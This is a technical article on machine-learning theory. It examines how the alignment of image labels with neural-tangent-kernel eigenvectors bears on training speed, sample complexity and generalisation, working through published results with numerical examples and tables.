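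To see how the measure depends on the labels, suppose there are four images, two from each class. The kernel value is 0.5 between an image and itself, 0.4 between different images of the same class and 0.3 between images of different classes. The true labels (1, 1, −1, −1) are an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.3, so yᵀK⁻¹y = 4/0.3 ≈ 13.3. Swapping one label from each class gives (1, −1, 1, −1), an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1, and raises yᵀK⁻¹y to 40. The measure is 2.6 for the true labels and 4.5 for the swapped labels, which is the right order, although both values are far too large to be useful error bounds with so few images.

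Averaged over coin-flip labels, yᵀK⁻¹y equals the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. Every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2. Under that constraint, the sum of the 1/λᵢ is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which makes it 2n. The average square of the measure is therefore at least 4, which corresponds to a measure of 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative on random labels, as it should be.

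Arora and colleagues also randomised the labels gradually. They chose a portion p of the images and replaced their labels with coin flips, in both the training and the test data. The expected result follows from a short calculation. Two different images both keep their true labels with probability of about (1 − p)², so on average yᵀK⁻¹y becomes

(1 − p)² × (its value for the true labels) + (1 − (1 − p)²) × (its value for random labels).

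With 20% of the labels randomised, the weight on the random value is already 36%. In the experiments, the measure rose with the randomised fraction p in nearly the same way as the test error.

Some of this agreement was unavoidable. The formula makes the measure rise whenever the true labels are better aligned than random ones, and the test error has to rise because even a perfect classifier gets half of the coin-flip test labels wrong. The experiment shows that the measure separates true labels from random ones, but it does not test whether the measure ranks two real tasks correctly or predicts the benefit of more data.

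Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) answered the second question for a different kernel in *More Than a Toy*. They used the norm of the smoothest function that fits the labels exactly, in the kernel's sense of smoothness, divided by √n. The squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, so this is the measure of Arora and colleagues without the factor √2. They computed it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with the empirical kernel of an untrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. As the training set grew, the test error of kernel regression fell but the measure rose. Over many combinations of dataset size and regularisation strength, the correlation between the two was −0.58. For four other image collections, with kernels from pretrained networks, it was between −0.48 and −0.79.

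This does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the error it limits falls, and the theorem covers only two-layer networks. But it means the measure cannot explain why a kernel does better with more photographs.

The measure does behave well for smooth targets. If the labels are yᵢ = α(β · xᵢ)ᵖ, where the degree p is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that

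√(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖ᵖ

for any number of examples. The bound on the test error then falls as 1/√n, and it is larger for higher degrees. (The restriction to even degrees reflects the missing odd frequencies of networks without bias terms.) The result also limits the label power on every single eigenvector. Each term (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ is at most the whole sum, so the label power on vᵢ is at most λᵢ times yᵀK⁻¹y. For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1 and α = 1, it is at most 9λᵢ.

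So a target that is smooth in the kernel's sense is aligned with the kernel over the whole spectrum. The labels of photographs do not seem to be that smooth. Wei and colleagues conclude from the growth of the norm that it is best to treat the function behind the labels as having infinite norm. Real labels are much better aligned than random ones, but apparently less well aligned than any low-degree polynomial of this kind.

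### How quickly label power falls

Arora and colleagues compared projections by eye, whereas Marreddy and Liu looked for a formula. They used two ReLU networks, one with five fully connected hidden layers of 512 units and one with five convolutional layers followed by a three-layer classifier. They divided the CIFAR-10 training set into 500 batches of 100 images, computed the empirical kernel of each batch and averaged the results, because very small eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately for a large matrix.

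Outside the top few eigenvectors, label power was roughly proportional to the square of the eigenvalue. With random labels, label power would not fall with the eigenvalue. The square relationship also appeared on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a ten-class version of Tiny ImageNet, and it persisted throughout training.

The exponent of 2 does not seem to hold for image labels in general. Wei and colleagues estimated how kernel eigenvalues and alignment decline in the infinite-data limit. For the untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their estimates imply that the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−1.54) and the label power as i^(−1.07), so label power scales as the eigenvalue raised to about 0.7. The exponent is also about 0.7 for their two other untrained cases, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

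The two groups used different networks and very different methods. A batch of 100 images has only 100 eigenvectors, while Wei and colleagues based their estimates on how kernel regression behaves as the dataset grows. The difference matters because label power falls more slowly than the eigenvalue when the exponent is below 1. The terms (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ then increase as the eigenvalues get smaller, which fits the growing norm.

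### The loss bound

Marreddy and Liu also measured the initial residual, the difference between the untrained network's outputs and the labels. Its power was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue, again outside the top few. If cλᵢ replaces the initial power (vᵢ · r₀)² in the decay formula, the loss after t steps is about

(c/2) Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ.

They compared this expression with training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The expression followed the measured loss closely. An older bound, in which the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλmin at each step, stayed almost flat because it covers the worst case, where all the error lies on the slowest eigenvector.

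In the introduction's example with two eigenvectors, ηλ is 0.5 for the fast one and 0.005 for the slow one. A residual that follows the proportional law has 99% of its power on the fast eigenvector. After 20 steps, 0.8% of its squared error remains, compared with 82% if all the error lay on the slow eigenvector.

The theorem assumes that the proportional law holds for every eigenvector, but the fit leaves out the top few, which contribute most to the sum early in training. The smallest eigenvalue no longer determines the training speed, but it still determines the required width. For a network with five hidden layers, the width has to grow as 1/λmin³⁴, so halving the smallest eigenvalue multiplies the required width by about 17 billion.

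The residual law is also weaker evidence about the labels than it may seem. When the eigenvalue λ is small enough, a power proportional to λ is far greater than one proportional to λ², so nearly all of the residual on those eigenvectors must come from the untrained network's random outputs. The last stage of training mostly removes these outputs. Arora and colleagues avoided this by starting with very small weights.

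The initial outputs can affect generalisation too. Li and colleagues describe a theoretical result for very wide, fully connected networks that start from standard random weights. The test error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions, however smooth the target is. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 20 times as many examples. The match between the loss bound and real training is therefore good evidence for the decay formula, but only weak evidence that the labels make training fast.

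### Two close inputs

Marreddy and Liu explain the square law with the proof about two nearly identical images that the introduction outlined. Its steps show where the exponent of 2 comes from.

Scale the kernel so that each of the two images has the value 1 with itself, and let φ be the angle between their gradients. The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1 − cos φ and label power (y₁ − y₂)²/2. The next step relates φ to the angle θ between the images. Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, derive an exact formula for an infinitely wide network with L hidden layers. For small angles it reduces to

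cos φ ≈ 1 − Lθ/2π,

so the small eigenvalue is about Lθ/2π. It shrinks in direct proportion to θ because rectified linear units switch on and off. A unit with random weights is active for one image and inactive for the other with probability θ/π, and such a unit contributes to only one of the two gradients.

Under the assumption that |y₁ − y₂| is at most a constant C times the distance between the images, the label power is at most C²(1 − cos θ), or about C²θ²/2. The eigenvalue is proportional to θ, so the label power is at most proportional to the square of the eigenvalue.

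Without the rectified linear units, the network computes a linear function of the image. Liu and Hui show that the gradients are separated by the same angle as the images in this case. The small eigenvalue becomes 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2. The table compares this with the two-layer kernel of Arora and colleagues, taking C = 1.

| Angle θ (radians) | Small eigenvalue, rectified linear units | Small eigenvalue, linear network | Largest possible label power |
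|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0183 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.00162 | 0.000050 | 0.000050 |
| 0.001 | 0.000159 | 0.00000050 | 0.00000050 |

Each time the angle shrinks tenfold, the possible label power falls by a factor of 100, while the eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 10 with rectified linear units and 100 in the linear network. The same two images with the same labels thus give an exponent of 2 with rectified linear units and 1 in the linear network. The exponent of 2 comes from the kink in the rectified linear unit, and the data contribute only the θ² in the last column.

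Measuring the exponent in networks with smooth units, such as tanh, could test this. These units don't switch abruptly, so the small eigenvalue should also shrink as θ² and the exponent should be about 1. Both of Marreddy and Liu's networks used rectified linear units, so their measurements cannot separate the two cases.

### Does the proof explain the measurements?

The assumption about labels is weaker than it looks, because some constant C satisfies it for any finite set of distinct images, even if the labels are random. With labels of ±1, the label power on the difference between two close images is 0 if their labels match and 2 if they are opposite, so it doesn't shrink gradually with the angle. C only has to be large enough for the closest pair with opposite labels, and the bound then allows the full power of 2 at that pair. The proof limits label power only if images from different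 classes stay well apart as the dataset grows. Marreddy and Liu acknowledge that for classification the assumption amounts to a margin between the classes.

The residual provides a sharper test. Marreddy and Liu explain its alignment by noting that an untrained network also gives similar outputs for similar images. But then the residual meets the same condition as the labels, with a larger constant, so the proof also limits its power to a fixed multiple of λ², where λ is the eigenvalue. The measured exponent was about 1, and a power proportional to λ eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of λ² as λ shrinks. The proof therefore cannot describe the range in which Marreddy and Liu made the measurement, perhaps because the eigenvalues there were not small enough or did not come from close pairs.

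The second possibility is quite likely because of the batches. A batch of 100 images contains 4,950 pairs, and the full training set of 50,000 contains about 1.25 billion. All 500 batches together include only 0.2% of the pairs, so most of the closest pairs are split between batches. The proof's mechanism should therefore be weak in these measurements.

When Marreddy and Liu extend the proof to larger datasets, the eigenvector becomes the difference between the two images plus a small correction on all the others. The correction's size depends on the inverse of the other images' kernel matrix. If those images also contain close pairs, that matrix has small eigenvalues and its inverse is large, so the correction may not be small. The argument therefore works best for an isolated pair. Marreddy and Liu expect more close pairs to produce more such eigenvectors, but they do not prove it.

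A dataset of tight clusters is a better model of many similar images. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, analysed clusters that each belong to a single class. In the extreme case, the images in each cluster are identical, and so are their rows in the kernel matrix. Any pattern whose values sum to zero within every cluster then has eigenvalue zero. The labels are constant within each cluster, so none of their power lies on these patterns. With 10,000 images in 20 clusters, all the label power lies on at most 20 eigenvectors.

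This derives label alignment from "similar inputs have similar labels", and it covers both the top and the bottom of the spectrum. But for clusters whose points are not quite identical, the theorem holds only if the scatter is at most the number of classes divided by the number of images, n. For two classes and 10,000 images, that limit is 0.0002, compared with a length of one for the cluster centres, and two photographs of different cars differ by far more than that.

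### What the square law implies for generalisation

Marreddy and Liu put their law for the labels into the complexity measure. If the label power on each eigenvector is cλᵢ², then

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ cλᵢ²/λᵢ = c Σᵢ λᵢ.

They conclude that the test loss is at most of order (Σᵢ λᵢ)/n. This leaves out the square root in the original bound and treats c as fixed. For the kernel of Arora and colleagues, the eigenvalues add up to n/2, so the expression equals 1/2 for any number of images and, with c fixed, the bound would not improve with more data.

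But c cannot be fixed. The total label power is n, since every label is ±1, so c must equal n divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all n² entries of K, or about n²q, where q is the average squared kernel value between two images. Therefore c ≈ 1/(nq). With the square root restored, the bound becomes

√(2c × (n/2)/n) = √c ≈ 1/√(nq).

If a typical kernel value is 0.3, then q = 0.09, and 10,000 images give a bound of about 3%. The bound improves with more data at the usual rate of 1/√n.

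However, the bound no longer includes the labels. If the law held for every eigenvector, it would fix the label power on each one, and the bound would depend only on the images. Any two ways of dividing the same photographs into classes that both obeyed the law would then get the same bound, even if one were harder to learn than the other.

The differences between tasks must therefore come from departures from the law, and an obvious place to look is the top few eigenvectors, which the fit leaves out. Suppose that one near-constant eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0.3n, and that the remaining eigenvalues add up to 0.2n and their squares to 0.001n². If the square law holds only for the remaining eigenvectors, the bound for 10,000 images is about 14% when they hold half of the label power and 7% when they hold a tenth. Applying the law to all the eigenvectors gives 3%. In this calculation,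 a task is easier when the top eigenvector holds more of the label power, and the fitted law does not describe that share.

The 1/√n rate also conflicts with Wei and colleagues' finding that the measure grows with n. At least for their kernels, the square law cannot hold down to the very small eigenvalues of a large dataset.

Oymak and colleagues bound the error another way. They choose an eigenvalue cutoff, stop training early and count the label power below the cutoff as lost. If that is a fraction s of the total, it adds 2√s to their bound on the classification error. This avoids dividing by tiny eigenvalues, but the bound is small only if the alignment is very strong. If 1% of the label power lies below the cutoff, the bound is at least 20%, and keeping this term under 5% requires a fraction below 0.07%.

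The approach also greatly reduces the required width, which only has to grow with the logarithm of n if the cutoff suits the data. But the width must also be proportional to 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is a precision setting that adds at least 12ζ to the bound. Keeping that addition below 10% takes about 200 million hidden units, up to an unspecified constant.

### Similar images and similar labels

At the top of the spectrum, a simple identity connects alignment with similarity. For labels of ±1, the product yᵢyⱼ is +1 when two images belong to the same class and −1 when they do not. The sum

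yᵀKy = Σᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ

is therefore the total kernel value of all same-class pairs minus the total for all different-class pairs. Written in terms of the eigenvectors, the same quantity is Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · y)². It is large exactly when the label power lies on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. In the example with four images, it is 1.2 for the true labels and 0.4 after the exchange.

By this measure, alignment between the labels and the top eigenvectors means that images of the same class have higher kernel similarity, on average, than images of different classes. The two statements are equivalent, so neither explains the other. Arora and colleagues' finding is still informative, because a similarity score based on raw pixels might not have separated aeroplanes from cars. But it shows how well the score suits the classes, not that the top eigenvectors are low-frequency functions.

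The two-point proof concerns the other end of the spectrum, where the labels of nearest neighbours matter, not those of the average pair. Similarity can match the labels in one of these ways but not the other. For example, if each class consists of many tight clusters scattered at random among those of the other class, nearest neighbours share a label, but the average similarity is no higher within a class than between classes.

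Alignment can still tell us more than the everyday statement, because it distinguishes between kernels that both treat nearby inputs as similar. Li and colleagues compare two kernels on the interval from 0 to 1, min(x, x′) × (1 − max(x, x′)) and min(x, x′), with the target sin(2πx). Both kernels have sine waves as eigenfunctions, and their eigenvalues fall at the same rate. The target is the second eigenfunction of the first kernel. The eigenfunctions of the second kernel are all flat at x = 1, where the target is steep, so it takes infinitely many of them to build the target.

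With noisy labels and the best regularisation, the test error after training on n examples falls as 1/n for the first kernel and as 1/n^0.75 for the second. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 10 times as many examples with the first kernel and about 22 times as many with the second. The target is equally smooth in both cases, so we could not have predicted the difference from the idea that similar inputs have similar labels.

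## Predicting how many samples a kernel needs on digits and photographs

Fast training on a fixed set of images does not guarantee correct answers on new ones, so label alignment could explain the speed without explaining generalisation. Testing claim 4 requires a theory that predicts test error from the alignment. The bound of Arora and colleagues gives only an upper limit on that error, and a closely related measure rises with more data while the real error falls. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, instead calculated the typical error of kernel regression. They extended a theory from Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*.

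Both theories concern squared error, not the share of misclassified images. For classification, each class has its own target function, which is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others, and the total error is the sum of the errors on these targets.

### The error formula

The theory uses eigenfunctions, which are defined for every possible input, instead of eigenvectors, which cover only the training examples. It needs five quantities:

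- n is the number of training examples.
- λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the i-th eigenfunction, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. The matching eigenvalue of the n × n kernel matrix is roughly n times as large, at least for the top eigenfunctions.
- pᵢ is the target's power on that eigenfunction, the counterpart of label power for all inputs.
- σ² is the variance of any random noise in the training labels.
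- δ is the ridge, a setting that trades accuracy on the training labels for smoothness. With δ = 0, kernel regression matches every label exactly.

The eigenvalues, the ridge and n determine a threshold κ, which is the positive number that satisfies

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

Each term of the sum is a number between 0 and 1, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). It is the fraction of the target's component along eigenfunction i that the fitted function recovers on average. The expected squared error on new inputs is then

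E = [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² pᵢ + γσ²] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ².

The first part adds up what the fit misses along each eigenfunction, and γσ² is the noise it picks up. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for how the fit varies between random training sets. This version uses the notation of *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) and is algebraically the same as the formula of Canatar and colleagues, whose κ is n times as large.

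L is close to 1 for eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are far above κ, and close to 0 for those whose eigenvalues are far below it. As n grows, κ falls below smaller and smaller eigenvalues. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues therefore need fewer examples, just as they need fewer steps of gradient descent.

The formula is an approximation. To derive it, Bordelon and colleagues worked out how the average fit changes when one example is added, and replaced the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. They reached the same result with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is not mathematically rigorous. Canatar and colleagues also used the replica method, and treated the eigenfunctions' values on random inputs as if they were Gaussian. The evidence for the formula therefore comes largely from experiments.

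### Three eigenfunctions and two targets

Suppose a kernel has only three eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the ridge δ is 0.85, and the labels contain no noise. With 10 examples, κ = 0.1 solves the equation, because the three fractions are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which add up to 1.5, and δ/κ is 8.5, for a total of 10.

An aligned target has 90% of its power on the top eigenfunction, 9% on the middle one and 1% on the last. For the aligned target, the missed power is

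0.9 × 0.09² + 0.09 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 0.91² ≈ 0.038.

Here γ is 0.108, so the error is 0.038/0.892, or about 4.3% of the target's total power. A misaligned target has the same shares in reverse order.

| Examples | κ | Fractions recovered | Error, aligned target | Error, misaligned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 | 4.3% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.0087 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.53 | 0.29% | 20% |

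The kernel, inputs and eigenvalues are the same for both targets, but the misaligned target has a larger error after 100 examples than the aligned one has after 10.

Canatar and colleagues describe where a target's power lies using the cumulative power C(ρ), the share that falls on the top ρ eigenfunctions. For the aligned target, C(1), C(2) and C(3) are 90%, 99% and 100%. For the misaligned one, they are 1%, 10% and 100%. They prove from the error formula that if one target has a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ, it also has a lower error for every number of examples. The error is an average of the missed shares (1 − Lᵢ)², weighted by the target's power, and the missed share is smaller for larger eigenvalues, so moving power towards the top eigenfunctions lowers the error.

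This result assumes noise-free labels and the same kernel and inputs for both targets, since a different kernel would also change the eigenvalues. It also doesn't rank the targets when the two curves cross. In the example, a target with 80% of its power on the top eigenfunction and 20% on the last has an error of 19% after 10 examples, compared with 28% for a target entirely on the middle one. But after 100 examples, the first target has an error of 4.4% and the second 0.7%.

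Under these conditions, two targets with the same C(ρ) must have the same relative error. So, to the extent that the formula is accurate, kernel regression on the same inputs cannot give very different test errors for equally aligned targets, which was the introduction's first counterexample to claim 4. Networks whose kernels change during training still could.

### Zeros and ones, eights and nines

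Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on two MNIST tasks, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, using the NTK of a two-layer network. They trained on 50 random subsets of each size, and the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves. The error fell faster with more examples for 0 and 1 than for 8 and 9.

The eigenvalues for the two pairs of digits were very similar, so they could not account for the difference. The cumulative power rose much more quickly for 0 and 1 than for 8 and 9. When the researchers plotted the digits along the top two eigenvectors, zeros and ones formed clearly separate groups, while eights and nines did not.

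They then compared all of MNIST with CIFAR-10, using a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls as the squared distance between two images grows. Again, the eigenvalues were similar but the cumulative power was very different. MNIST had far more of its power on the first few eigenfunctions. The formula's predictions matched the measured errors on both datasets.

For kernel regression, these experiments are good evidence for claims 1 and 4. They also go further than comparing true labels with random ones, because all the labels here are real and the alignment still separates an easy task from a harder one. The proof about C(ρ) does not strictly apply because the tasks use different images, and Canatar and colleagues call this use of it heuristic. But the full formula, which includes each dataset's own eigenvalues, does apply.

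About half the power of such 0/1 labels is in the constant pattern, whatever the digits look like. This raises the curves for both pairs of digits by about the same amount, so it cannot explain the gap between the curves. With ten classes of equal size, the constant pattern holds only 10% of the power, so two-class and ten-class curves are not directly comparable.

These experiments leave claim 2 open because nobody measured the frequency of the eigenfunctions. On a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are harmonics, the theory connects frequency with the number of examples. There are about dᵏ/k! independent harmonics of degree k in d dimensions, and Bordelon and colleagues show that the error on them starts to fall when n reaches about that number. In a related test with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian kernel, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210, the numbers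 of eigenfunctions of degree 1 and 2.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks on harmonics of a single degree. A four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer began to learn degree 2 only after about 200 examples, and it did not learn degree 4 with any amount of data they tried. Both results matched the prediction. On 8,000 MNIST digits, kernel regression with a three-layer NTK and a trained network had nearly the same error, and the formula predicted both errors.

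### When more data makes the error worse

The formula also predicts that noisy labels can make a larger training set worse than a smaller one. The simplest case is a kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues, no other eigenfunctions and no ridge. With n examples, where n is below 100, every fraction Lᵢ is n/100, and so is γ. For a target with a total power of 1, the error becomes

E = (1 − n/100) + σ² × (n/100)/(1 − n/100).

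If the noise variance is 0.1, the error is 0.6 with 50 examples, 1.0 with 90 and 9.9 with 99. Past 100 examples it falls, reaching 0.1 with 200. Near 100 examples, the fit can only just match all the labels, so it reproduces the noise exactly and makes very large errors on other inputs. With more than 100 examples it can no longer match every label, and the noise begins to average out.

Canatar and colleagues found a milder peak on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after adding noise with variance 0.5 to the labels. They separated the error into the error of the average fit and the variation between fits from different training sets. The error of the average fit fell steadily with more data, and the variation alone caused the peak. A larger ridge reduces the peak, and in the example with equal eigenvalues the best ridge is σ² in their units for every n.

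Real kernels avoid the extreme version because they have a long tail of small eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue λ far below κ, the fraction λ/(λ + κ) is close to λ/κ. The tail therefore adds about (sum of the small eigenvalues)/κ to the equation for κ, just as a ridge equal to that sum would. So a kernel can match its training labels perfectly and still behave as if it had a ridge. This helps explain how a very wide network can fit noisy labels without losing all ability to generalise.

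If the target has power in the tail, that power acts like label noise and disturbs the estimates of the other components until there are enough examples to learn it. Power on an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of zero always acts as noise. In a two-layer network without bias terms, for example, any part of the target at frequency 3 would interfere with learning the even frequencies.

### Why no kernel is good at everything

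Simon and colleagues call the fraction Lᵢ the learnability of an eigenfunction. For any target f whose average square is 1, they define learnability as the average, over all inputs, of f multiplied by the function that kernel regression learns from n examples of f. A learnability of 1 means that the kernel recovers an eigenfunction at its full size, and 0 means that it recovers none of it.

They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of mutually perpendicular targets add up to n if the ridge is zero, and to less than n otherwise. Unlike the error formula, this conservation law is exact. It holds for every kernel and every individual training set, provided the kernel matrix is invertible.

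To see why, suppose there are only ten possible inputs, three of which are in the training set, and take ten targets, each nonzero at a different input. For the three targets that are nonzero at a training input, the kernel fits the nonzero value exactly, so the learnability is 1. For the other seven, all the training labels are zero, so the kernel learns the zero function and the learnability is 0. The total is therefore 3. Because the learned function depends linearly on the labels, this total is the same in every orthogonal basis, including the one formed by the kernel's eigenfunctions.

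Simon and colleagues checked the law on a circle of ten points with four architectures, which had one or four hidden layers and one of two types of unit. The total equalled the number of examples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for trained wide networks.

A kernel that learns real labels from few examples must therefore be worse at learning other functions. With 100 examples, there are 100 units of learnability to divide among the eigenfunctions. If the top 100 eigenfunctions take up 95 units, only 5 remain for all the others. A different architecture or more suitable inputs can change how the units are divided, but not the total. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes this as a zero-sum competition among the eigenfunctions.

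The law also gives a precise limit for parities, the counterpart of sine waves for strings of bits. Take strings of d bits with d odd, and a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the parities of all subsets of the bits. Half of these, 2^(d−1) in total, involve an odd number of bits. An earlier theorem shows that among them, the learnability never rises with the size of the subset, so the parity of all d bits has the lowest. It cannot exceed the average, which is at most n/2^(d−1), and its squared error is therefore at least

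(1 − n/2^(d−1))².

For 21 bits, the kernel needs more than 500,000 of the roughly 2 million possible strings to get its error below 0.25. So for this artificial problem, the odd-sized parity that is hardest for the kernel also has the highest frequency.

The conservation law alone doesn't imply that kernels learn smooth functions more easily, though. It would also hold for a kernel whose large eigenvalues all belonged to rapidly oscillating functions. The law supports claim 4 only by ruling out the possibility that kernels do well on photographs because they do well on everything.

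### Training time and the number of examples

The decay formula from the introduction describes the error on the training examples. It can describe generalisation only if the same order of learning holds on inputs the network has not seen. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved that it does, up to a chosen stopping time. The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks roughly as exp(−λt) over the whole distribution of inputs, where t is the training time. The approximation is best for the largest eigenvalues.

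Bowman and Montúfar's theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. For a fixed stopping time, the width has to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, far less than the seventh power in the proof of Arora and colleagues. This smaller width is enough because the weights cannot move far in a short time. Learning eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues takes longer, so each time the smallest eigenvalue of interest halves, the theorem requires 64 times as many examples and 256 times the width. The theorem also requires smooth units, which excludes rectified linear units. Bowman and Montúfar note that it cannot describe the later part of training, when the kernel adapts to the target.

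Time and data can also limit learning together. Simon and colleagues use the known result that stopping gradient descent early has almost the same effect as adding a ridge. A training time t corresponds to a ridge of n/t. Early in training this ridge is large, and κ is close to 1/t whatever the number of examples. At this stage the network has learned the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above 1/t, and more data would hardly help. Later, κ levels off at a value that depends on n, and from then on only more examples would help.

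This fits a pattern in practical networks, where test error early in training hardly depends on the size of the training set. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Kernel regression on MNIST produced test-error curves of the same shape, and their formula predicted where the curves for training sets of different sizes separate. So in kernel regression, label alignment determines both the speed of training and the benefit of more data. The comparison with the ResNet is looser because the kernel experiment used different images and a different architecture.

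Other tests compared the formula with trained networks more directly. On two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Simon and colleagues found that it agreed well with fully connected networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment the agreement remained good even at a width of 20. But Canatar and colleagues found that with enough examples, a network of 50,000 hidden units deviated from the kernel prediction on an artificial target. These results give claim 3 some support for fairly small fully connected networks, which are not the kind people usually train on photographs.

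### Kernels from real image networks

Wei and colleagues studied the empirical kernels of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained kernels classified images well. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel misclassified 6.7% of the test images, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the whole network and 14.0% for a linear classifier on its last layer.

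They predicted the error of these kernels with generalised cross-validation, a method from 1978 that needs only the training set. If the n × n kernel matrix has eigenvalues μᵢ, the ridge δ leaves a fraction δ/(δ + μᵢ) of the labels' component along eigenvector i unfitted. The predicted test error is the training error divided by the square of the average of these fractions. For example, if the average is 0.4, the predicted test error is about six times the training error.

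Wei and colleagues compared the predictions with measured errors for many training set sizes and ridges. The correlation between the two was 0.979 to 0.999 on five combinations of dataset and network. They also tested a formula that used only the eigenvalues, with two free parameters fitted to the measured errors. Its correlation was 0.977 on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network but 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST with an untrained one, so eigenvalues alone don't predict the error reliably.

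Their estimates of how quickly the error falls make the role of the labels clearer. Suppose n examples let the kernel learn roughly the top n eigenfunctions, and the label power on the i-th falls as 1/i^(1+α). The label power beyond the n-th is then proportional to 1/n^α, and so is the error, which means it falls faster when α is larger. The eigenvalues set the order of the eigenfunctions, but the rate depends only on the label power. The table compares the predicted rates with those measured using the best ridge at each n.

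| Images | Network | Eigenvalues fall as | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, untrained | 1/i^1.66 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, pretrained | 1/i^1.35 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, untrained | 1/i^1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 1/i^1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, untrained | 1/i^1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
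| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 1/i^1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining helped by aligning the kernel's eigenfunctions more closely with the labels. It also made the kernel more complex. The eigenvalues of pretrained kernels fall more slowly, so their learnability is spread over more eigenfunctions.

These results support claim 4 for kernels but weaken the original proposal about networks. If the measured rates on CIFAR-10 continued, halving the squared error would take more than 100,000 times as many images with the untrained kernel and about 70 times as many with the pretrained kernel. The labels of photographs may align much better with an untrained kernel than random labels do, but still too weakly for efficient learning. The pretrained kernel's better alignment came from training on another set of photographs, a process that the fixed initial kernel cannot describe.

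### Where the alignment comes from

To apply their formula to real images, Canatar and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions and the target's power from the whole labelled dataset, including the test images. Bordelon and colleagues had done the same with their 8,000 digits. Wei and colleagues call this kind of formula the omniscient risk estimate, because it requires full knowledge of the inputs and the target. The curve for eights and nines is therefore not an ordinary forecast, because anyone who could compute it would already have the labels and would not need to predict how well a kernel could learn them.

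The agreement is still informative, because the researchers did not adjust the formula to fit the measured errors, and a list of eigenvalues and powers need not give the right error for 50 examples or for 500. In kernel regression, once the alignment is known, it can predict how many examples a task needs. The idea that "similar inputs have similar labels" cannot, so this answers the question raised in the introduction about whether alignment can predict anything more.

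The formula does not explain the alignment itself. It predicts that 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 8 and 9 because more of their label power lies on the top eigenfunctions, but it takes that fact from the labels. It would work just as well for a meaningless task. If someone divided photographs into two groups by the sign of the kernel's third eigenfunction, the formula would probably predict a low error, even though the groups might not match any category that people use. The theory cannot explain why the division between aeroplanes and cars should be more like this one than like a random one.

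Generalised cross-validation avoids the need for test labels, but it doesn't fill this gap. The training error it starts from is

(1/n) Σᵢ (δ/(δ + μᵢ))² (vᵢ · y)²,

where (vᵢ · y)² is the label power on eigenvector i. Labels with more power on small eigenvalues leave a larger training error, and the method scales that error up. So it also measures the alignment from labels that already exist.

The eigenfunctions are easier to obtain in advance than the target's power because they depend only on the images and the architecture, but estimating them well takes more than a modest sample. Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues measured on CIFAR-100 kept changing as they added images, and that the trend at one sample size could be misleading. Simon acknowledges that the eigenfunctions of the NTK are unknown in all but the simplest cases. A fuller explanation would derive the eigenfunctions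 from simple statistics of the images, then show why the labels people give to photographs have so much power on the top ones.

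## Predicting which functions are easy from the covariance of the pixels

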